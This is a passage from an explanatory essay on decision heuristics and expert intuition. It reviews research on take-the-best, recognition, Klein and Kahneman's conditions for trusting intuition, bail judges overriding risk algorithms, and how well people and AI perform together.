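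Rieskamp applied this theory to an experiment with 24 people in which a correct answer earned 7 pence and each of six facts cost 1 penny. The estimated starting scores averaged about 52 for take-the-best and 74 for a weighted sum, which gave people a 41% chance of using take-the-best. If they used it ten times and earned 5 pence each time, its score would rise to 102 and the chance to 58%. The experimenters judged that 11 of the 24 were using it by the end. People therefore had to learn that take-the-best was profitable, although they could see the prices from the start.

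The theory also explains why people get stuck on one strategy. Someone who nearly always uses take-the-best seldom finds out that another strategy has become better. In a study by Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, 79% of participants used take-the-best in a task that favoured it. When the task changed to favour a weighted sum, only 27% of those who had started with the version favouring take-the-best were using a weighted sum.

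These percentages come from Rieskamp's reanalysis, which compared take-the-best with a single alternative, a weighted sum. Bröder and Schiffer had included several alternatives and found fewer people using take-the-best. Any estimate of how many people use a strategy therefore depends on which other strategies the researcher considers.

People also use take-the-best more under time pressure, as one would expect if the rule saved effort. The effect of a distracting task is more surprising. The table gives the share of people whose choices fitted take-the-best in two other experiments by Bröder and Schiffer.

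| Condition | Share fitting take-the-best |
|---|---|
| Facts on the screen | 20% |
| Facts recalled from memory | 44% |
| Take-the-best pays slightly better, full attention | 60% |
| The same, while counting nines in a stream of digits | 26% |

The memory result supports Gigerenzer's view that people stop early when search is hard. The counting result doesn't fit the idea that adding up cues takes too much mental effort, because most distracted people apparently kept doing it. They seem to have been too busy to notice that the simpler rule paid better. Bröder also found that, in tasks that rewarded take-the-best, people who used it were slightly more intelligent than other participants. Bröder and Newell conclude that in fairly small problems, choosing a strategy is harder than carrying it out. When people had to recall the facts, however, a distracting task made them use take-the-best more.

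Larger problems give simple rules more of an advantage. In the studies Pachur reviewed, where people could see all the information, the share using a one-reason rule ranged from 0% to 81%. In Pachur's own experiments, people judged which of two diamonds was more valuable from either four or eight attributes. More of them used take-the-best when there were eight. Those who still added up all eight were slow and made many mistakes. A likely reason is that people can take in about four objects at a glance but have to count larger groups.

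All of this assumes that people switch between separate strategies. They might instead use a single process, gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold that they can raise or lower. With a low threshold they would stop early, as in take-the-best, and with a high one they would do something like a weighted sum. Bröder and Newell think the data fit both accounts.

### Does a familiar name settle the matter?

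Under the recognition heuristic, people must choose the familiar name whatever else they know. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), who invented the heuristic, argue in their review *The recognition heuristic* that it consistently predicts the choices of a substantial proportion of people, even when other cues point the other way. Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011), in another paper titled *The recognition heuristic* and co-written with Gigerenzer and Goldstein, also conclude that recognition has a special status among cues and that people use it adaptively.

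The critics accept that people usually pick the name they know, but they object that other knowledge usually favours the same option. Someone who has heard of Milan but not of Modena probably also knows that Milan has a famous football club. Bröder and Newell list five studies, including one by Rüdiger Pohl, that suggest people rarely ignore such knowledge. In a study by Pachur, Bröder and Julian Marewski, it affected the choices of half the participants even under conditions that suited the heuristic. The other half apparently stayed with the recognised name, which is compatible with the supporters' summary.

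Benjamin Hilbig, Edgar Erdfelder and Pohl found a way to separate the two explanations. Let *r* be the probability that someone relies on recognition alone, and *b* the probability that their other knowledge gives the right answer. They will choose the recognised city with probability

- *r* + (1 − *r*)*b* when it really is the larger one
- *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*) when it is the smaller one

The difference between these two rates is (1 − *r*)(2*b* − 1). A person who relies on recognition alone has *r* = 1 and always chooses the recognised city, so the difference is zero. Suppose instead that someone chooses the recognised city in 88% of pairs where it is the correct answer and 82% of pairs where it is not, and that *b* is 0.6. Then 0.06 = (1 − *r*) × 0.2, so *r* is 0.7. If recognition is valid in 80% of pairs, this person picks the recognised city 87% of the time but relies on recognition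 alone only 70% of the time. Counting how often people choose the familiar name therefore overestimates how often they use the heuristic.

Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014) applied a model of this type to published data in *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*. They found that people relied on recognition more when they also knew something else about the recognised object. Such knowledge should make no difference if recognition alone mattered. How strongly a person remembers a name seems to matter too.

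### Theories that compete with the simple rules

Recent studies compare computer-generated theories with take-the-best and tallying. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model invent thousands of everyday prediction problems and trained a neural network to solve them. The network relied mainly on one cue after training on problems that ranked the cues by importance. It weighted the cues almost equally after training on problems that gave the direction of every cue, and unequally when it had neither kind of information. People showed the same three patterns in earlier experiments by Marcel Binz and colleagues.

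The network was also the best-fitting model for about 73% of participants in an experiment with two cues and 63% in one with four. The models it was compared with included a one-cue rule and equal weights. But those participants knew neither the ranking nor the direction of the cues, so simple rules were unlikely to describe their choices well. The study supports Gigerenzer's idea that people's methods suit their environment. It gives less support to the idea of a toolbox of separate rules, because a single learning system produced both kinds of behaviour.

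Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, went further by automating the search for theories. In their system, AutoCog, language models write theories as programs and design experiments for which two theories make different predictions. The system runs the experiments on people recruited online, then revises the weaker theory. One search began with take-the-best and a weighted sum, and ran ten experiments with 250 participants. The winning theory weights each cue by its validity raised to a power that differs from person to person.

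With a power of 0, all the weights are 1, which is tallying. With a power of 1, the weights are the validities themselves. With a power of 5, validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6 become weights of about .59, .33, .17 and .08. These weights are non-compensatory, so the weighted sum always chooses as take-the-best does. The simple rules are therefore special cases of the theory, but the theory describes only choices, so it cannot show whether someone whose choices fit a high power adds up the cues or stops at the first one that distinguishes the options.

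The winning theory also predicted choices from a 2014 experiment better than the rules did. Its mean squared error in the share of people choosing each option was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. Its predicted shares were typically about 19 percentage points off, while the two simple rules' shares were about 28 points off.

A second search used ratings on a numerical scale instead of yes-or-no cues. This time the winning theory was a weighted sum in which the same advantage counts for more at the low end of the scale. In a new, preregistered experiment, people chose between an option that led 1 to 0 on one rating and an option that led 5 to 4 on another. They chose the first in 58% of cases. Take-the-best and tallying depend only on which value is higher, so neither can explain this preference.

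Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran AutoCog on simulated participants instead, using Centaur, a language model trained on human answers from 160 psychology experiments. They then tested the resulting theories on the ten human experiments from the second search. The best theory had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying. Like take-the-best, it goes through the cues in order of validity. It can stop at a large enough difference, and it computes a weighted sum only if no cue ends the search.

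The simple rules did badly as a complete account of these choices. But the participants saw every rating at no cost, and earlier work had found that few people use take-the-best in small problems like these. The comparisons also use averages over participants, so if some people used take-the-best and others tallied, the average could look like a weighted sum that none of them had computed.

### Rules without awareness

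The clearest example of a rule that works without awareness is one for catching a ball. If the ball is already high in the air, a player can catch it by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. That angle depends on the ratio of the ball's height to its distance, so as the height falls to zero, the distance must too. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that dogs chasing a Frisbee, and bats and dragonflies chasing prey, also keep the angle constant. Dogs can't state the rule, so following it doesn't require words. But unlike judging an applicant, catching a ball gives the player constant visual feedback.

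The experiments on take-the-best provide little evidence that people use simple rules without knowing it. In their second and third experiments, Newell and Shanks asked participants how they had decided. Ten of the 12 in one and 21 of the 24 in the other gave descriptions that matched what they had done. These included both people who had followed take-the-best and people who had kept buying facts after finding a difference. Those who used the simple rule therefore seem to have used it deliberately. Pachur also describes a study of how airport customs officers decide which passengers to search. Take-the-best fitted the choices of almost two thirds of the officers better than a strategy that weighs all the cues. That makes it plausible that experienced people judge by one reason at work, but a good fit to their choices cannot show whether they were aware of doing so.

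It is well established that many people decide by simple rules in some conditions, especially when facts are costly or have to be recalled, but much less certain that gut feelings in general are such rules. Recognition is the most promising case, since a familiar name comes to mind at once, but for many people it is one cue among several. Finding out which rule, if any, produced the interviewer's feeling about Ben would take further tests. For example, a researcher could show the interviewer many invented files in which grades and interview ratings disagree, record the choices, and then ask how the interviewer made them.

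## When can an expert's gut feeling be trusted?

Fire commanders often decide within seconds, with lives at risk, and cannot always explain afterwards how they did it. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers seldom remembered choosing between options, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the points, the officers had recognised a familiar kind of situation and known what to do. They had compared options at only 18 points, and at the other 11 they had to invent a course of action. By their own estimates, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

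Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*. The commander recognises the situation, thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out in this building. The commander orders the action if it seems to work, and otherwise changes it or turns to the next most plausible one. Like Simon's house seller, who accepts the first good enough offer, the commander never ranks all the options. In Scientific American's *Can We Rely on Our Intuition?*, Klein describes the imagining as the deliberate part. He thinks acting on recognition alone would be too risky, and that a full analysis would take so long that the fire would get out of control.

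A fire officer once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and his colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

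The interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide but weak evidence that they decide well. The officers described memorable incidents, sometimes years later, and the researchers did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. One incident suggests that recognition depends on familiarity. A fire at an oil pumping station lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. Officers compared or invented options at 12 of the 22 decision points in that fire, but at only 17 of the 134 in all the other incidents.

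Research on nurses in neonatal intensive care provides a better check on accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked them about particular babies and drew up a list of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which became the basis of a training course.

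### Where the two men agreed

Kahneman had learned the opposite lesson from assessing Israeli officer candidates. Even after he knew how poorly his assessments predicted performance, he still felt that he could tell how each new candidate would do. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree about most things, concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that cues available to the expert reliably predict what happens next. The expert must also have had long practice in that environment, with prompt and clear feedback.

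A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bets win more often in the long run, so players can learn to recognise them. By contrast, public information about a company hardly helps anyone predict its share price, because the price already reflects it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of people who read newspapers.

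Chess shows how much practice can achieve when the environment never changes. Larrick and Feiler (2015) describe in *Expertise in Decision Making* how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud about their next move. Masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves and worse ones. William Chase and Simon later found that after a brief look at a position from a real game, masters could reconstruct it much better than novices, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years to learn.

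### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can also make people confident in a mistake. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment *kind* if people receive prompt and accurate feedback, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a doctor of the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease and his predictions seemed to be right.

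Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later widened the definition. They call an environment kind if the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they use it, and wicked if it does not. A commander who has learned from hundreds of house fires may therefore have poor intuitions about a damaged skyscraper, even though the feedback from those fires was accurate.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on how well experienced professionals perform. Kahneman and Klein repeat his lists.

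| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

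Most of the professionals in the first column judge things, and most of those in the second predict what people will do. Shanteau thought experts do better when outcomes are predictable, feedback is good and the thing they are judging stays the same while they judge it.

Kahneman and Klein suspect that people in most professions have good intuition for some of their tasks but not others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler make the same point about financial analysts, who can estimate what a company is worth but can't predict whether its share price will rise. Skill at one task makes people overconfident at the other, and clients can't easily tell which tasks an expert is good at.

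The two conditions are easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Kahneman and Klein admit that nobody could be sure beforehand how Tetlock's study would turn out. Poor performance by experts also does not prove that their environment is irregular. Shanteau lists college admissions officers among the poor performers, yet the study by Dana and colleagues showed that students' results are fairly regular. The trouble must therefore lie in which cues interviewers notice and what they learn from their mistakes.

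### What they still disputed

Kahneman and Klein agreed that most everyday intuitions are sound, but disagreed about how often professionals have compelling intuitions without the skill to back them up. They also measured skill differently. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same job, for example by asking whether a fire would have spread less under another captain. Kahneman's colleagues compare the professional with the best available formula. A clinician can be as good as the best clinicians and still do worse than a formula, so the two groups may reach opposite verdicts on the same person.

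Kahneman and Klein also felt differently about formulas, which on average do at least as well as experts. When an organisation resists a formula, Kahneman tends to see the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt formal methods. But they agreed that formulas should replace loan officers' judgement of personal loans, where defaults are rare and hard to foresee. They also both liked the *premortem*, a technique Klein invented. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why.

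The difference over standards matters most in practice. At a burning house, the alternative to the commander's intuition is a novice's intuition or a delay, so the commander only needs to be better than other people. A bank has records of thousands of loans, and a statistical model built from them may judge better than an experienced loan officer, even one who beats a trainee.

### Does analysis spoil an expert's judgement?

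If experts' knowledge consists of patterns they recognise, asking them to reason step by step might prevent them from using it. Erik Dane and colleagues tested this in two experiments with American students, which Medical Xpress described in *In decision-making, it might be worth trusting your gut* (2012).

In the first experiment, 184 students watched 13 clips of basketball shots and rated the difficulty of each shot. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a successful college team's coaches. Some students gave their first impressions, while others spent two minutes listing what makes a shot difficult and then used their list. Students who had played competitively for at least three years in high school counted as experts. In the second experiment, 239 students judged whether ten designer handbags were genuine, and those who owned more than three bags of the two brands counted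 as experts. The intuitive group saw each bag for five seconds and the analytical group for 30 seconds.

In both experiments, experts did better than novices when they went by first impressions, but not when they analysed. The experts did about as well with analysis as without it, so the results show that expertise helps intuition, not that experts should avoid analysis. The researchers' university nevertheless presented the findings as a case for trusting one's gut. Intuition did save the experts time, at least with the handbags. The standard for being an expert was low, and in the basketball experiment the right answer was itself a judgement by experts.

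A 2004 study of skin diseases, which Larrick and Feiler describe, gives clearer evidence that analysis can make an expert's judgement worse. Doctors made diagnoses from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better if they read the list first, presumably because it drew their attention to signs they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. All the signs on it were accurate, but only some mattered, and the experienced doctors already knew where to look.

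### Sleeping on it

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, that people without special expertise choose better if they stop thinking. In a study he and his colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, people read about four cars, each with twelve features. Some then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others solved puzzles. In the distracted group, 60% chose the best car, compared with only 25% of those who had thought about it, which is what guessing would give. When each car had only four features, thinking worked better. Dijksterhuis concluded that the unconscious mind can weigh more information than the conscious mind, and newspapers advised readers to sleep on hard decisions.

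The design favoured distraction for reasons that have little to do with the unconscious. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that people saw the features one at a time and had to think about them from memory. The researchers also scored people by whether their choice matched a tally of good features, so a cup holder could matter as much as fuel economy. In later studies, people rated how much each feature mattered to them, and most chose the car that their own ratings favoured, whether or not they had been distracted.

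Other laboratories had mixed results. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker found no clear advantage for unconscious thought among 98 students, and little evidence of one in 17 experiments combined. Only five of the 17 had found a significant benefit, and those had the smallest samples. Supporters replied in 2011 with a larger analysis that found a small average benefit and listed the conditions under which it was strongest.

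In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) then tested 399 students under those conditions. Each student chose once after thinking and once after three minutes of distraction with word-search puzzles, so a difference in results could not come from one group being cleverer. About 60% chose the best option either way, so distraction gave no advantage.

The idea that distraction improves judgement still has some support. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, tested 822 people and found a benefit in two of three experiments. In *Not Merely Experiential*, distracted students rated possible roommates more accurately but did not choose better ones. This benefit is too unreliable to base advice on. Even a reliable one would tell us little about experts, because the participants had not learned through practice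 to recognise patterns in these tasks.

### Managers who rated themselves

Managers seldom get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but a survey of 122 firms seems to show that intuition serves them well anyway. In *When an Educated Guess Beats Data Analysis*, Acar and West (2021) asked managers in advertising, publishing, software and digital firms how they had last decided which new project to develop. The managers relied most on tallying, and no more on analysis than on instinct. Analysis slowed decisions without making them more accurate. Instinct combined with simple rules did as well as analysis and took less time.

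However, "accurate" here means the managers thought they had made the right decision. Nobody checked whether the projects made money, and no one could know how the rejected projects would have done. A manager who followed a strong instinct would probably feel right about it, so the survey can't distinguish good intuition from the illusion of validity. The finding about speed is more believable, although the managers estimated that too.

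In Lambert (2021), *Going with your gut can result in better decision-making*, Acar advises experienced managers to trust their instincts under extreme uncertainty. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, instinct is least likely to be good there, because there are few regularities to learn. Simple rules may still do well, but that is a reason to write down a rule rather than trust a feeling. In a 2017 study of purchasing managers, Lutz Kaufmann and colleagues measured success by the prices the managers negotiated and the quality and punctuality of deliveries. Managers who analysed their decisions did well, as did those who combined analysis with intuition. Those who relied purely on experience or on emotion did not do well.

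### A forecaster and an interviewer

A weather forecaster estimates the chance of rain every day and learns within 24 hours whether it rained. Air pressure, wind and the weather farther away are reliable cues. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain.

Forecasters can become this accurate because they can see their mistakes. Suppose a new forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days, but it rains on only 80 of them. If 90% were right, the number of rainy days would seldom differ from 90 by more than six. The forecaster can therefore tell that 90% was too high and start saying 80% in similar weather.

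Now suppose the admissions interviewer sees 30 applicants a year and accepts ten, feeling 90% sure that each will pass the course. Suppose also that 80% of all applicants would pass, and that the interviewer's impressions are unrelated to which ones. In a typical year, eight of the ten accepted students pass. In more than a third of years, nine or ten do, which seems to confirm the interviewer's confidence. The 20 rejected applicants would have passed just as often, but they went elsewhere, so the interviewer never learns this. After ten years, the interviewer can remember about 80 students who were accepted and passed.

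The results also arrive a year late, and the interviewer may have influenced them. If the interviewer also teaches on the course and gives favourite students more help, that help partly causes their success, just as the doctor caused the typhoid.

The interviewer's confidence is therefore never corrected the way the forecaster's is. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of information fit together, not on how good the information is.

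Suppose Ben's quick answers, easy manner and apparent enthusiasm each correlate .2 with later marks. If the three impressions were unrelated, their sum would correlate .35 with the marks. But they all come from the same short talk, and people who make one good impression tend to make the others. If the impressions correlate .8 with one another, their sum correlates only .21 with the marks, hardly better than one of them alone. The interviewer is most confident when all three agree, but impressions that nearly always agree add almost no information to one another.

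## Should experts be allowed to overrule the formula?

Interviewers may misjudge how reliable their impressions are and still notice things that grades and test scores leave out. An admissions office can combine an interviewer's judgement with a formula in several ways. It can add the interviewer's ratings of Anna and Ben to the formula as another cue. It can average the interviewer's prediction of each applicant's marks with the formula's. Or it can let the interviewer see the formula's scores, 0.40 for Anna and 0.30 for Ben, and give Ben the place anyway. Courts, hospitals and employers that use predictive algorithms usually let a person make the final decision in this way.

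### Ratings from the expert, weights from the formula

The classic evidence for using experts as a source of cues is Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease. Pathologists' ratings of separate features predicted survival when a formula combined them, but their overall ratings did not. Dawes adds that all 193 patients in the study died, and that some of the correlations between overall rating and survival time were in the wrong direction. The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because they were rating severity, while the regression's weights were fitted to the survival times. Still, Dawes concluded from such results that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information.

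### Splitting the difference

Whether averaging helps depends on how much the expert knows that the formula doesn't. Suppose that a firm's formula and its managers predict job performance with the average accuracy that Kuncel and colleagues found, .44 and .28, and that the two sets of predictions correlate .5 with each other because they use much of the same information. If the firm standardises and averages them, the result correlates

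(.44 + .28)/√(2 + 2 × .5) = .42

with performance, which is slightly worse than the formula alone. The best possible weights would count the formula five times as heavily as the person, and would raise the correlation only from .440 to .445. A plain average beats the formula only if the two sets of predictions correlate less than about .34.

The case for averaging an expert's prediction with a formula's is stronger when the two are equally accurate, because a plain average is then never worse than either one, however much they overlap. Doctors and statistical models are about equally good at ranking patients by risk, so averaging makes more sense there than in hiring.

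### Sixty-two bail judges

Overriding a formula has to meet a higher standard than averaging its answer with the expert's, because an override discards the formula's answer. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert reverses its answer in 100 of them. If the expert picks those cases no better than chance, 20 reversals will correct a mistake and 80 will introduce one, so the number of right answers falls to 740. To break even, the expert must pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times the chance rate. If the formula were right in only 600 cases, the expert would need to find its mistakes at only 1.25 times the chance rate.

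Meehl wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they overrule the table. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, came close to doing this for bail judges in a large American city. Judges there receive a report on each defendant, with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and went against the recommendation in 18% of them. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released.

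Some judges may override the algorithm only because they want fewer people in jail, which doesn't show poor judgement. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct in that group with estimated misconduct among the 80% the algorithm rated safest. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used differences between judges with similar cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. For example, suppose the misconduct rate among defendants below a certain score is 14% for judges who release 85% of them and 15% for judges who release 95%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 15.5% if everyone were released.

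On these estimates, defendants released by the judges committed misconduct 2.4 percentage points more often than the algorithm's choices would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

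The better judges had similar experience to the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This looks like Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic. The better group was a tenth of the 62 judges, or only about six people, so the contrast between the groups is tentative.

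A court would struggle to leave discretion only to the good judges, because the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to show reliably who was good, even though the judges averaged about 610 cases each. It could more easily add the useful facts to the score. The study is also weak evidence about experts who examine a case closely, because these judges usually made up their minds from the report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings seldom lasted five minutes.

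Evidence from other fields mostly points the same way. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode the recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

### When the machine is the better partner

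The same question arises more broadly when people work with artificial intelligence (AI). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

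The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, and two of those tasks show the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
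| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. That would explain the results in the table, though the experiments did not test it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. The results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

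People in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right. None of them compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't.

Clinicians now work with language models, which are not strictly formulas because they can give different answers to the same question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten published studies that compared clinicians with and without such a model. Clinicians with a model scored about five percentage points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment, but this figure comes from two studies, and a new study's result would be expected to fall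 anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The clinicians saved no time overall. Their written notes improved, but between 26% and 36% contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model by itself.

In one of the starker results, the language model GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning on real patient cases, while doctors using it had 76%. The result appears in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article by Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Two of the four have commercial interests in AI-run care, and nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulations. But the models have improved a good deal since these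 tests, so AI probably now outperforms doctors in more cases.

### Why people turn formulas down

No clinician was known to have beaten Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor once tried it but, according to Dawes, dropped it because it made obvious errors. The clinicians made more errors, though theirs were presumably less obvious.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to rely on a formula after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people could earn money for accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though they had seen it do better than people. They forgave a person's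 mistakes more readily than a formula's. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result in 2019. After estimating such things as a stranger's weight from a photograph, their participants moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail and were mostly comparing it with strangers' opinions. The preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was their own estimate, and professional forecasters discounted its advice, which made them less accurate.

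In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, Highhouse (2008) argues that employers resist formulas because of two beliefs they seldom state. The first is that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly, so a formula with visible errors must be a bad one. The second is that people get better at predicting behaviour through experience. Dawes had encountered the first belief in a dean. A formula's scores correlated .4 with later ratings of graduate students, while the admissions committee's judgements correlated .2, but the dean dismissed the formula, writing, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variation and the committee 4%, and wondered why the dean thought the other 84% was predictable.

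Some of the resistance to formulas comes from self-interest rather than error. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2021), in *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, reviewed 21 articles and found that people who select staff or students dislike losing autonomy and receive less credit for a decision when a procedure determines it. Letting them help design the procedure makes them more willing to use it.

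Teaching people why formulas predict better also helps, though not by much. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) asked 171 people, mostly students, to predict the first-year marks of 20 applicants to a Dutch psychology course, and of 20 more a month later. They saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement, along with a regression's prediction based only on the grades and the test. After each prediction they learned the actual mark. Half the groups first watched a ten-minute video on why formulas predict better, and half could earn up to €5 for accuracy.

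People who had watched the video stayed closer to the formula, by 0.72 standard deviations at first and 0.44 a month later. The gap narrowed because the others had moved towards the formula, not because the viewers had moved away from it. The viewers' predictions were also clearly more accurate at first, but that advantage was almost gone after a month. Earlier studies had found that paying for accuracy makes people abandon a formula, but here payment made them follow it slightly more. Every group did worse than if they had copied the formula's answers. The correlation between their predictions and actual marks was lower than the formula's by .19 without the video, .16 with it, and .10 with both the video and payment. The formula had a small advantage because it was fitted to the same pool of applicants, but with 192 applicants and two cues this accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

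### Reasons that are not mistakes

A judge who disagrees with a formula's cut-off is making a choice about values, so Angelova and colleagues are right not to count the disagreement as an error in their comparison. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits to the individual that average scores don't record. This is a good reason to let people set the goals and the cut-off, but a weaker reason to let them re-rank the cases.

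People also want somebody to answer for a decision that goes wrong, and the law often assumes that somebody will. Medical liability, for instance, presupposes a supervising doctor. But accountability does not seem to make people use formulas better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Advice to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which suggests that judges find it less risky to release someone when they can point to a formula. In the city with 62 judges, pretrial officers could also request an exception to the recommendation. They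 did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to ask for harsher treatment. This is understandable, since a release can lead to a widely publicized crime, while a needless detention attracts no such attention.

Experts are often the first to notice that conditions have changed. But an outdated formula affects every case, so updating it, as Ohlin did each year with the Illinois parole table, is better than having experts correct it one case at a time. The city in the bail study suspended its risk score altogether in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews that the score relied on.

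Exceptions like Meehl's broken leg call for an override, but they can't improve the overall record much because they are rare. If the expert in the earlier example reversed only ten of the formula's 1,000 answers and was right nine times, right answers would rise from 800 to 808. An organisation can get most of this benefit by allowing overrides only for a specific fact that plainly matters and that the formula doesn't include, and asking the expert to write it down. For example, an expert might be allowed to override the formula because an applicant was seriously ill during the school exams, but not because the applicant seems stronger.

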